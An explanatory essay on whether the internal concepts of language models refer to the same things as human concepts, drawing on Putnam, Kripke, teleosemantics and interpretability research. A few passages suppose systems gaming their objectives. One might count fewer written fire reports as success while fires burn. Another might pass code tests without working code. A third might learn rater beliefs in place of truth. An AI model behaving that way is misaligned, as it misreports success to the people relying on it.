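# Whether an AI system's internal concepts refer to the same things as human concepts

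## What does it mean for two concepts to refer to the same things?

People use concepts to sort the world and to think about things that are absent. Someone with a concept of fire can recognise a fire, expect it to burn, and wonder whether there is one in the next valley. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also uses the word "fire" competently, and researchers can often find a pattern of activity inside it that appears when the topic is fire. Whether that pattern refers to the same things as the human concept is a question for the philosophy of language and mind as much as for engineering. The answer affects how far people can rely on such a system to carry out an instruction as they meant it.

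*Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. Many take it to be a mental representation, a word-like item in the mind that combines with others to form beliefs and desires. Some take it to be an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about cats. Others take it to be an abstract object, the meaning of a word, which different thinkers can grasp. Cognitive scientists mostly work with mental representations, and that view also suits the study of AI systems because it gives investigators something to look for inside the system.

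A concept's reference is its relation to the things in the world that it is about, and its extension is the set of things to which it applies. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) described the extension of "rabbit" as the set of rabbits. He called this a severe idealisation, because a set has definite members, whereas some plants are neither clearly trees nor clearly something else. He also noted that if every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, though they differ in meaning. Their extensions differ once possible creatures are included, since there could be an animal with a heart and no kidneys. It is more useful to compare concepts across possible cases as well as actual ones, because two concepts can agree on everything anyone has met so far and still differ on the next case.

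### Inside a language model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the model uses these vectors to estimate how probable each possible next token is. During training, an algorithm compares the estimate with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. After training on hundreds of billions of words, tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The vectors also change with the surrounding text, so "fire" has a different vector in "forest fire" than in "fire the manager".

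These vectors make up the model's activity, and an internal representation is a pattern in that activity that carries information the model uses. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls such a pattern a representation only if it also stands for something, as the numeral "2" stands for the number two.

Much of the research on such patterns looks for directions. A vector *x* with a thousand entries is a point in thousand-dimensional space, and a direction *v* is a line through that space. The product *v* · *x* measures how far the point lies along the line. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the linear representation hypothesis, according to which models encode high-level concepts such as sentiment or honesty as directions or small bundles of them. If a model has a direction for fire, *v* · *x* should be high when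 the text is about fire and low otherwise.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from the activity. For example, they record the vectors *x* for passages with and without fire, then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *x* + *b* is positive when the passage contains fire and negative when it doesn't. Researchers have to choose the property before they train a probe, which isn't necessary with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to express each vector as a sum *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where the *d*s are directions from a very large dictionary and nearly all the *a*s are zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and a person or another model labels it after examining the inputs that activate it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats the relation between these features and human concepts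 as an open question.

Researchers use steering to test what a direction does. They add a multiple of the direction to the model's activity, replacing *x* with *x* + *αv*, and watch how the output changes. Chalmers reviews the best-known example, from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The study used a dictionary of 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model's output kept returning to the bridge. Other bridges can also activate this feature, so the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is not enough to establish its extension.

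### Reference, conception and Twin Earth

A firefighter and a small child can both think about fire, though they think of it very differently. The philosopher Patrick Butlin separates three ways in which their concepts might differ. The first is content, which two concepts share exactly when they refer to the same things. The second is cognitive significance, which concerns how concepts present themselves to the thinker. A reader who knows of George Orwell and Eric Blair, but not that they were the same man, has two concepts of him and so can learn something from the sentence "Orwell is Blair". Cognitive significance applies primarily to concepts within one mind, which makes it awkward for comparing a person with a machine.

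Butlin's remaining term, conception, is the body of information a thinker associates with a concept. The firefighter knows about fuel loads and ventilation, and the child knows that fire is hot. Their conceptions differ, but the child can learn about fire from the firefighter because both are talking about the same thing. A model that has only read about fire might have a very odd conception of it, but that alone would not show that its concept refers to something else.

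Putnam's best-known argument concerns the opposite case, in which two thinkers match internally but refer to different things. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, almost exactly like Earth, where people speak English and call the liquid in their lakes "water". The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam supposed that a typical English speaker on Earth at that date, Oscar₁, had a counterpart on Twin Earth, Oscar₂, who was his exact duplicate in feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. He held that Oscar₁'s word "water" nonetheless referred to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, and that their scientific communities would have needed about fifty years to find this out.

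Putnam holds that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, and that chemistry did not later narrow the word's meaning. On his account, a speaker who points to a glass and says "this is water" means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff that he and his neighbours have mostly called "water". Whether two liquids are the same depends on the liquids themselves, however much research it takes to find out. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would therefore have been wrong, even though nobody alive could have corrected him.

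Now suppose engineers on each planet train a language model on writings from before 1750. The two collections match word for word, and the resulting models have identical parameters, so an investigator would find the same things inside both. If Putnam is right, and the models' "water" states refer to a liquid at all, they refer to different liquids, and the investigator would have to find out where the texts came from to tell which. Chalmers accepts that interpreting an AI system may require facts about its environment. He also thinks that mental states have a narrow content that depends on internal states alone, and that for many purposes a description such as "the clear liquid around here" can replace "water". The two models would share that description, but "around here" would make it refer to H₂O on one planet and XYZ on the other.

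### What a "fire" state might refer to

Suppose researchers find a state in a model that becomes active when fire comes up, and they label it "fire". The label is their guess at what the state refers to. It might refer to combustion (the chemical process), anything that looks like flames, whatever people call fire, or passages about fire. An ordinary report of a campfire fits all four candidates, because something burns, flames are visible, people call it a fire, and the report is itself a passage about fire. Less ordinary cases fit some of the candidates but not others.

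| Case | Combustion | Visible flames | Whatever people call fire | Passages about fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol burning in daylight with a flame too pale to see | Yes | No | Yes, once they notice it | No |
| Peat smouldering underground | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An LED fireplace | No | Yes, in appearance | Sometimes | No |
| A burning house in a novel | No | No | Yes, within the story | Yes |

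If the researchers meant combustion and the state refers to visible flames, the model has a proxy concept, which agrees with the intended concept on the cases examined but differs elsewhere. Combustion is an imperfect match for the everyday concept of fire, since fuel burns in a car's cylinders and few people would call that a fire. What the candidate "whatever people call fire" covers depends on usage. If everybody stopped calling smouldering peat a fire, it would no longer cover peat, even though the chemistry had stayed the same. A speaker can leave the meaning of a word to experts without using it to mean "whatever people call by that name". Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still applied to elms.

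People debating AI and reference often fail to distinguish three questions: what a system's words refer to, what its internal states refer to, and whether those states have the same extension as human concepts. A smoke alarm that plays a recording of the word "Fire!" illustrates the difference. The word plausibly refers to fire, since it is an English word that somebody chose for its meaning. The alarm's internal state, if it refers to anything, refers to smoke. The state's extension differs from that of the human concept of fire, because burnt toast sets the alarm off and a clean alcohol flame may not.

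For language models, all three are in dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that the words a model outputs may inherit their reference from the community whose writings it was trained on. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that what an utterance refers to often depends on a specific intention of the speaker, beyond a general intention to speak the language. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that even if the words inherit their reference, their history does not explain what organisation inside the model allows that reference to guide its behaviour. An internal state can also refer to something real and still have the wrong extension. For example, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, mention an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf"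 to the snow in the background of wolf photographs.

### How far people's concepts differ

Asking whether a model's concept has the same extension as "the human concept" assumes that humans share one. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much people's concepts vary. They recruited 1,799 participants online and gave half of them ten common animals and the other half ten American politicians. Each participant received one target, such as "finch", and chose which item in each of the 36 pairs of the other nine (a whale and a penguin, for instance) was more similar to it. Every pair appeared twice, which let the researchers distinguish stable differences between people from careless answers. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

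People repeated their own answer 88% of the time. Agreement between different people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. The 33% cannot be a plain rate of matching answers, because random pairs of people must match about half the time or more when a question has only two possible answers. The main analysis is better evidence. It used a statistical model that sorts people into groups by their answers and uses few groups unless the data support more. With samples of up to 100 people per concept, it found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70% for animals and between 13% and 33% for politicians. Participants did not expect these differences and, over most of the range of actual agreement, guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them.

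A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about the features of the same animals and politicians, gave similar counts. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Marti and colleagues conclude that most people one meets do not share one's concept of a given thing. In Butlin's terms, the study measured conceptions. Everybody who answered questions about Abraham Lincoln was presumably thinking of the same man, yet the study found more variants for politicians than for animals. So reference can apparently stay the same while conceptions vary widely. It would be unreasonable to require an AI system's conception of fire to match the human one, because humans don't share a single conception of it. The experiments did not ask people to classify borderline cases, such as an LED fireplace,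 so they leave open how much the extensions of people's concepts differ in those cases.

### Preventing fires and avoiding harm

A person words an instruction to an AI system using their own concepts, but the system acts on it using its own. Rane and colleagues therefore argue that humans and AI systems need to align their concepts before they can align their values. They cite the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian because, they say, it had no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. Shared reference would not be enough to make a system safe. Chalmers observes that a model in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

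A system instructed to prevent fires may snuff out candles and leave peat burning under a moor if its "fire" state refers to visible flames. If the state refers to passages about fire, the system could count a drop in written reports as success even while fires kept burning. Trials on campfires and kitchen fires might not expose either fault, because fire, visible flames and passages about fire mostly occur together in those cases. The danger is greater with an instruction to avoid harm, since nobody can point to a sample of harm as one can point to a fire. A system whose concept of harm covered only visible injury, or only what people complain about, could behave well for a long time, until someone suffered a harm that was not visible or that nobody complained about.

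## What could make a state inside a machine refer to something in the world?

If a system's "fire" state refers to visible flames instead of fire, it still refers to something, though the wrong thing. Philosophers of mind have spent several decades asking how a physical state can refer to anything, mostly using brains as their example. They require an answer that doesn't rely on anything that already has meaning, such as a researcher's decision to label the state "fire", because that would assume what needs explaining. The answer can appeal to causes, learning and evolution. Coelho Mollo and Millière are among those who have applied the resulting theories to language models.

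### Correlation and error

Fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire. A state S carries information about fire when fire is more likely given S than it is otherwise, that is, when P(fire | S) > P(fire). The simplest theory of reference is that a state refers to whatever it carries information about.

Carrying information is far too common to be enough for reference, since every effect carries information about its cause. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nobody thinks that they have content, as Cojocariu (2026) remarks in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*. Smoke and fire also each make the other more likely, but a word for one does not therefore refer to the other. Many philosophers therefore add that the system must use the state because of the information it carries. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex become active when an edge is in view, and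 later stages of vision use that activity to find objects such as food.

Use is still not enough, because a representation can be wrong. The edge neurons may also respond to Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see the outline of a triangle that nobody has drawn. Calling this an illusion implies that the neurons should respond to real edges, but a correlation doesn't establish what they should respond to. Drawings like this only make the correlation between the neurons and edges slightly weaker.

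The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose that fires activate a state in a camera-based fire detector, and that a red lamp in the mist sometimes activates it too. We would normally say that the state means "fire" and that the lamp activates it by mistake. But if the state refers to whatever activates it, then it refers to anything that is either a fire or a red lamp, and responding to the lamp is not a mistake. The same is true of anything else that activates the state, so the detector can never be wrong.

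A state's usual cause doesn't settle what the state refers to, because a state can carry a good deal of information about something that rarely causes it. In an invented example, a fire is present in one of every thousand readings, and the state is active in 90% of the readings with a fire and 1% of those without. When the state is active, the probability of fire rises from 0.1% to about 8%, but more than nine in ten of its activations have some other cause. Counting only causes under good viewing conditions doesn't settle the referent either, because nobody can say which conditions are good for detecting the referent without already knowing what it is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) also describes a horse in poor light that activates someone's "dog" state, and lists "dog under ideal conditions" as one more thing that the state might represent.

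Landau and Keren also point out that brain activity correlates with each stage on the path from a dog to a brain, including the dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina. For a language model the path is longer, running from a fire to a witness, to what she writes, to the tokens in the training text, and finally to a state inside the model. If correlation alone fixed reference, there would be at least as much reason to say that this state refers to the words as to say that it refers to the fire.

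### The teleosemantic answer

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that tie what a state represents to its function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because pumping kept past animals alive, which is why hearts still exist. Functions of this kind set a standard, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning.

The usual example of a representation is the activity of fly-detecting cells in a frog's retina. When a fly crosses the frog's field of view, these cells become active and the frog strikes. Frogs whose cells responded to flies ate better and left more descendants than frogs that struck at shadows, so the cells have the function of indicating flies. If a passing BB pellet activates them, they misrepresent it as a fly.

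A fire detector that learns can acquire a function in the same way. At first its state might respond to anything bright and red. Training penalises the detector for sounding at lamps, and its parameters change until the state responds mainly to fires. Training preserves the state in this form because it carried information about fires that made the detector's output correct. On the teleosemantic account, the state therefore represents fire, and it is in error when a lamp activates it, because responding to lamps did nothing to preserve it. The state can represent fire even if it often causes false alarms. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that when missing a predator could be fatal, an animal can benefit from a predator detector that is often wrong.

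Teleosemantics makes content depend on history, which invites an objection from Donald Davidson. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" would behave like anyone else, but his states have no history of selection, so on the classical theory they represent nothing. The same would be true of a language model whose parameters came from a random number generator, even if they happened to match a trained model's exactly. Nicholas Shea, whose version of the theory Landau and Keren favour for AI, accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but holds that they could acquire it as he learned from feedback. On this view, learning can give states content, as evolution does in the frog, and without that the theory could not cover machines at all.

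### Five kinds of grounding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether a learner that knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never seems to reach what the characters stand for. Researchers call the missing connection grounding, but they use the word for five different things, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière.

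Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as a "fire" state to fires. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of perception and action in the same system, such as the look of flames or the movement of pulling a hand away. Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "fire" to "smoke" and "burn". Communicative grounding is the work people do in conversation to make sure they mean the same thing, for instance whether "the fire" is the one in the hearth or the one on the hill. Epistemic grounding connects a word to stored facts, as in MYCIN, an early expert system that searched a base of medical rules to diagnose blood infections.

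Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can connect the dictionary learner's symbols to the world, because the other kinds connect representations to further representations, which leaves open what those are about. They allow a partial exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor grounding. Suppose that someone adds readings from a camera and a heat sensor to the dictionary. The learner could now discover that certain characters go with certain readings, but the readings are signals too, and something still has to make them about flames and heat.

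In the final version of their paper, published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A machine's internal state must stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Neither condition requires a body or a camera. In their view, a language model that passes commands to a robot's controller does not gain any new ability to refer merely because another part of the machine moves.

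Language models meet the causal condition indirectly, because people who have dealt with fires wrote much of their training text. Most people know of enriched uranium only through what others say or write, and they can still think about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model trained on text depends on such indirect links for everything, while people do not. Whether reference itself can pass through these links is a separate question about language. The selection condition is harder to meet, because predicting text does not seem like a task that would select for information about fires.

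### What training selects for

Butlin argued in 2021 that a pure next-word predictor represents words, not the things they refer to. He starts from the idea that a descriptive representation has the function of carrying information about some state of affairs, and that a part of a system has this function only because the information helps the whole system do its job. To work out what the parts represent, one should therefore ask what counts as success for the system and what it needs information about to succeed.

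He compares a medical triage chatbot with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The chatbot's job is to work out what is wrong with its user and recommend what to do. To do this well, it would probably build up a record of the user's condition, noting for instance a red patch on the calf, and its advice would tend to be good if the record was accurate. Such a chatbot has a use for states that represent skin and rashes, even if it receives only text. GPT-3's job was to continue a text in a likely way. It needed information about the words "skin" and "rash" to do that, but apparently none about skin or rashes.

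GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test without being given any examples. Butlin argues that it could do this without having information about the world, because true sentences are often common ones. The model can name the king who came before John because it represents that sentences such as "John succeeded Richard I" are frequent. One would therefore expect it to repeat popular misconceptions too. Butlin also argues that using GPT-3 for practical purposes does not make its states represent the world, because only the functions that guided an artefact's production or modification can fix what its parts represent. When someone uses a stone as a paperweight, for example, holding down paper is not a function that shaped the stone.

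A model trained to predict words could still have internal states that represent things in the world. Some of a frog's internal states represent flies, although they evolved because they helped frogs reproduce. Information about flies is useful for reproducing, and information about things in the world might likewise be useful for predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this case tentatively, and mainly for narrow domains with strict rules. A model can more easily predict the next legal move in a board game if it keeps track of the board, and researchers have found states in such models that encode the position and affect the output. There is less reason to expect a model to represent fire, because knowing what people tend to write about it may be enough to predict the words.

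Chatbots in public use have had further training that modifies the model, which counts in their favour by Butlin's own criterion. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to estimate a score for how much they would like any given answer, and training then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers while staying fairly close to its earlier behaviour. If people choose whichever answer is more accurate, a state that carries information about fires will help produce the preferred answers, and training will tend to preserve it for that reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as their most straightforward argument that language models meet the selection condition.

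Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as sums with known answers or code that must pass a set of tests, so the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. By Butlin's reasoning, a model trained this way could have states that represent what a program does when it runs, because the model's success depends on it. This conclusion doesn't apply to fire, because a program can't check whether there is a fire in the next valley unless somebody connects it to sensors. Even with code, a faulty program can pass the tests, and a model whose states carried information only about the tests would earn the same reward.

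### Whether a model borrows its contact with the world

Cojocariu, a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, agrees that training is a form of selection but argues that it selects for the wrong thing. A frog's cells indicate flies, and the frog must catch them to survive, so its states are tested against the same things they are about. A language model is tested on whether its text is acceptable. When a rater marks down a false answer about fire, she compares it with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with fire is only borrowed from the rater.

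He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. If the fly disappears, the frog's cells stop firing, but a model's associations with "fire" would stay the same if every fire on Earth went out. He imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. "Outside" soon comes to mean a lethal vacuum to them, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air.

The Mars case shows that the model's information is out of date, but the model could still be referring to something. A settler who slept through the journey and gave the same advice on waking would be dangerously wrong about conditions outside, and she could not be wrong about them without referring to them. Coupling is also too strict a requirement for people, who can think about animals that died out long ago. And a chatbot in use does have some coupling to the world. When a user types that a pan is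 on fire, a fire that is burning now is one of the causes of the model's state, although the model relies on the user to see it.

The point about raters is harder to answer, because a false statement that every rater believes earns as much reward as a true one. If training on their preferences selects for information about anything, it may select for information about what raters believe about fire rather than information about fire itself.

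Cojocariu's positive view is more radical. He holds that grounding consists in an organism's own experience of things, built up through repeated encounters. A child gets to know cats before she learns the word "cat", while a model starts with words and cannot work back to the encounters, and adding a camera to a model that learns from huge batches of data would not change this. He infers that no language-based test could distinguish a grounded system from a sufficiently fluent ungrounded one. Both claims depend on treating experience as part of grounding, which defenders of teleosemantics have no reason to accept, since they aim to explain reference by causes and functions alone.

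### Which thing the state refers to

Even if training gives a model's states functions that concern the world, it may not settle which part of the world they concern. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were flies, and flies were food. A frog that struck at flies was also striking at small dark moving things and at food, so any of these descriptions explains why it survived. Striking at a BB pellet is an error if the frog's cells represent flies or food, but not if they represent small dark moving things. The disjunction problem therefore arises for selection as well as correlation. Training on text leaves a similar ambiguity, because the things a model's "fire" state might refer to mostly occur together in what people write.

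Coelho Mollo and Millière think that if we treat theories of content as scientific explanations, it is misguided to worry much about this indeterminacy. That may suit their purpose of showing that a model's states can be about something outside language. But it does not help decide whether a state has the same extension as the human concept of fire, because that depends on the distinctions they set aside. They also accept that a model's contents may not correspond to human concepts at all.

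A training history can narrow down what a state refers to if it includes cases where the candidates differ. If the training covered smouldering peat and LED fireplaces, and rewarded only the answers that were right about combustion, then the state survived because it carried information about combustion rather than visible flames. Landau and Keren add that content depends on what the rest of the system does with a state. If a "fire" state leads a model to recommend cutting off the oxygen, that is some reason to think it represents combustion. Other candidates will still remain, because they match combustion in every case the training covered.

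*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) begins with a neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a credit score of 550, too low for the loan. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network's ten layers of 128 neurons, which doesn't answer her question. The bank then explains that the network learned from millions of old cases to match the scores human assessors had given, and that with other data it might have become a program for evaluating political affiliation. This history explains why the number has to do with credit, but it leaves open whether 550 refers to Lucie's creditworthiness or to the score an assessor would have given her, because training rewarded agreement with the assessors even when they were wrong.

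Cappelen and Dever want an externalist account of such outputs, on which content depends on facts outside the system, but they think the existing accounts are modelled too closely on human beings. To guide the search for a better one, they propose an "interpreter-centric" version of knowledge maximisation, a principle that generally favours the interpretation on which the subject knows the most. Suppose a detector misses smouldering peat and responds to LED fireplaces. The general principle would seem to favour "things that look like flames", because then the detector's apparent mistakes are correct responses. The principle may therefore pick out a single referent where selection history leaves several, but that referent could belong to a proxy concept that the detector's builders never intended. The interpreter-centric version could give a different result, because the people who rely on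 the detector want to know about fires.

The theories differ in the evidence that an investigator would need:

| Theory | Condition for a state to refer to fire | What one would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Fire is more likely when the state is active | How often the state is active with and without a fire |
| Teleosemantics | Evolution or training preserved the state because it carried information about fire | The history of selection, especially cases in which fire and its proxies came apart, and the state's effect on behaviour |
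| Butlin's argument from function | The system has a job that requires information about fires, and that job shaped how its makers built or modified it | What the makers trained the system to do, and what counted as success |
| Knowledge maximisation, general form | The system knows more if the state means "fire" than if it means anything else | The system's responses across many cases, scored under each candidate meaning |
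| Grounding in experience | The system came to know fire through its own encounters before it learned the word | How the system learned, since its performance in language would not count as evidence |

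## Can a system trained only on text refer to what the text is about?

A model trained only on text gets all its information about fire from what people wrote after seeing fires or hearing about them. Sceptics hold that such a model receives only strings of symbols, and that no amount of text could connect those symbols to the world. Others reply that "fire" already refers to fire in the training text, and that the model's use of the word inherits that reference. This dispute is mainly about what the model's words refer to, and drawing conclusions from it about the model's internal states requires further assumptions.

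### The sceptics' arguments

Harnad called the predicament of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary the symbol grounding problem. The argument is that each entry leads only to more characters, and that the relations between characters don't settle what any of them stands for, since the same pattern can fit different subject matters. Someone who already reads Chinese can interpret the characters, but then the interpretation comes from the reader.

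An AND-gate, a simple electronic component, makes the second premise plausible. It outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* points out that the gate's table of inputs and outputs is the same whether 1 stands for "bright", "activated" or "high voltage". A whole language has far more structure, which rules out many interpretations, but it is hard to see how structure alone could rule out all but one.

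In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied similar reasoning to language models. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk, but then the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be unable to give a useful reply, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

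Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or sounds. Meaning relates form to something outside language, especially to what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus in their thought experiment learns only from form, which contains no examples of that relation, so they conclude that nothing could learn meaning from form alone. Chatbots trained on far more text than the octopus overheard now give fluent advice about bears, so the story is a poor prediction of what such systems can do. The conclusion about meaning could still be true, because a fluent answer doesn't establish that its words refer to anything. But Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, observe that Bender and Koller's main argument concerns learning. A system might produce words that refer without having learned what they refer to.

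Putnam had raised a more basic doubt in 1981 by imagining an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has no thought of drawing him, so Putnam denied that the trail depicts him. In Mandelkern and Linzen's version, ants form a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but they have not said anything about Peano. If resemblance to meaningful text isn't enough for reference, a language model's output might not refer to anything either.

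Putnam's brains in a vat have much richer minds than an ant, but he argued that they can't refer to trees either. In his story, everyone has always been a brain in a vat, and a computer gives the brains experiences of a world like ours. This setup came about by chance, so no real tree ever influenced what the brains experience or say. Putnam assumed that a word can refer to a kind of thing only if it has a suitable causal connection with things of that kind. The brains' word "tree" has no such connection with trees, so it doesn't refer to them, even though the brains' experience is just like ours.

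Real fires did influence the text that language models learn from, so the models are better placed to refer to fire than the brains are. Putnam considered a machine that converses only in writing and conceded that it has some connection to apples through its makers' experience of them. He thought the connection too weak, partly because the machine would keep talking about apples even if they all disappeared. That objection resembles Cojocariu's demand for causal coupling. People's thoughts about extinct animals don't meet that demand either.

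### How a name passes from speaker to speaker

In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures published in 1980, the philosopher Saul Kripke explained how such an indirect connection could be enough. He rejected the view, held by many philosophers, that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it, because speakers often have a false description or none that fits only the person named. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist can still refer to him by name, even though the same description fits Murray Gell-Mann.

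In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch divides Kripke's account of how names refer into two parts. First, somebody fixes the reference of a name, either in the presence of the thing or by describing it, as when parents name a baby. Other people then pick up the name from the parents, and still others from them, and each refers to the baby by using the name as the previous speaker did. The actual history of this chain determines the reference, even if a speaker knows nothing about it.

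Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about Peano. It says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, but Gödel proved this. The one substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true only of Gödel, yet when Luke texts a friend that Peano proved incompleteness, he says something false about Peano. Luke would still refer to Peano if the man's contemporaries had called him something else and only later generations had named him "Peano", so Luke doesn't use the name to mean "the man whose contemporaries called him 'Peano'".

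Mandelkern and Linzen then imagine a language model that learns from the same text as Luke and produces the same false sentence. Luke's ignorance didn't prevent him from referring to Peano, so the model's ignorance should not prevent its word from referring to him. They agree with the sceptics that form doesn't determine reference. But the model's inputs, unlike the ants' pattern, are forms that people have used to refer, and the history of that use leads back to Peano even if the model has no access to it.

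Baggio and Murphy reject this argument in *On the referential capacity of language models*. They ask whether a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences would have any philosophical significance, even if it were as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They consider the answer obvious, and evidently mean no. But the inheritance view implies the same answer, because the trails don't come from anyone's use of a name.

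Mandelkern and Linzen give another example that is closer to a model's situation. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with anyone is a screen that displays text and sends messages straight from his brain. If he learned to converse more or less normally, most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. Like Putnam's brains, Izzy has never perceived a real tree, but the messages on his screen come from people who have. The example is more persuasive about isolated people than about machines, because readers may credit a human being with thoughts that they would not credit to a model.

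Mandelkern and Linzen treat a language model's apparently ordinary conversation as some evidence that it belongs to a speech community in the way Luke does. They leave that question open, and do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer.

### From "Peano" to "fire"

Koch defends a stronger conclusion while assuming that language models have no mental states. He argues that many of the words in their output refer to the same things as when people use them. His claim is about what the words refer to, not whether a model means anything by them. A model can't name anything by pointing at it, but it rarely has to, because the texts it learns from already belong to chains that people started. It could also pick up a new name from a user, but Koch notes that most current models do not add users' messages to their training data, so the reference would last only for that conversation.

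The argument also has to cover words that aren't names, such as "fire". Koch extends it to paradigm terms, whose reference speakers fix through typical examples, as Putnam's speaker did when he pointed to a glass of water. For "fire" the examples might be burning logs, forests and houses, and the word would apply to whatever is relevantly like them. On this view, a model can refer to fire without having encountered the examples itself, provided it got the word from people whose use goes back to them. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this causal strategy needlessly controversial. Koch has since defended it against Green's alternative, which draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin.

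Butlin applied a similar idea to concepts, though only for chatbots whose task requires information about the world, such as the medical triage chatbot. He relied on social externalism, the view that a concept's content depends partly on what the associated word means in the community. In the philosopher Tyler Burge's best-known example, a patient suspects that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is wrong, and he could not be wrong about arthritis unless his concept already referred to it.

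Butlin treats a chatbot's lack of experience as incomplete understanding of this kind. A triage chatbot has never had a headache, but it may know a lot about what causes headaches and how to treat them. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, understood English, and a person born without legs can understand a report that someone kicked the winning penalty. Butlin acknowledges that these people had other senses and limbs to draw on, so their cases are less extreme than the chatbot's. But like the firefighter and the child, they share concepts with people whose conceptions differ from theirs.

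Several mechanisms might give a chatbot's concept the content of a public word. One is deference, which means using a word as the community or its experts use it. If a chatbot classifies a pen mark as a tattoo, and stops classifying such marks that way after a user corrects it, its concept is following other people's usage. Another mechanism is reliance on what people report. Someone who can't recognise a curlew may rely on a friend who can, much as they would rely on an instrument. A chatbot could likewise have a state that becomes active when users say they have a headache, and so keep track of headaches through their reports.

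### Does borrowing a reference require an intention?

In Kripke's account of how a name's reference passes from speaker to speaker, each person who picks up the name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If Kripke heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it to refer to the French emperor. A model without intentions seems unable to meet this condition.

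Koch distinguishes several versions of the condition on a speaker's intentions. A demanding version requires the speaker to intend to refer to a particular person, who must be the person other speakers mean. A milder version requires her to intend to refer to whoever the others refer to. The mildest requires only that she not intend to use the name differently. The condition might apply only when a speaker learns the name, or every time she uses it. Koch thinks that reference requires no intention that a model couldn't form, and that training sustains reference by making the model apply words as people do in its source texts.

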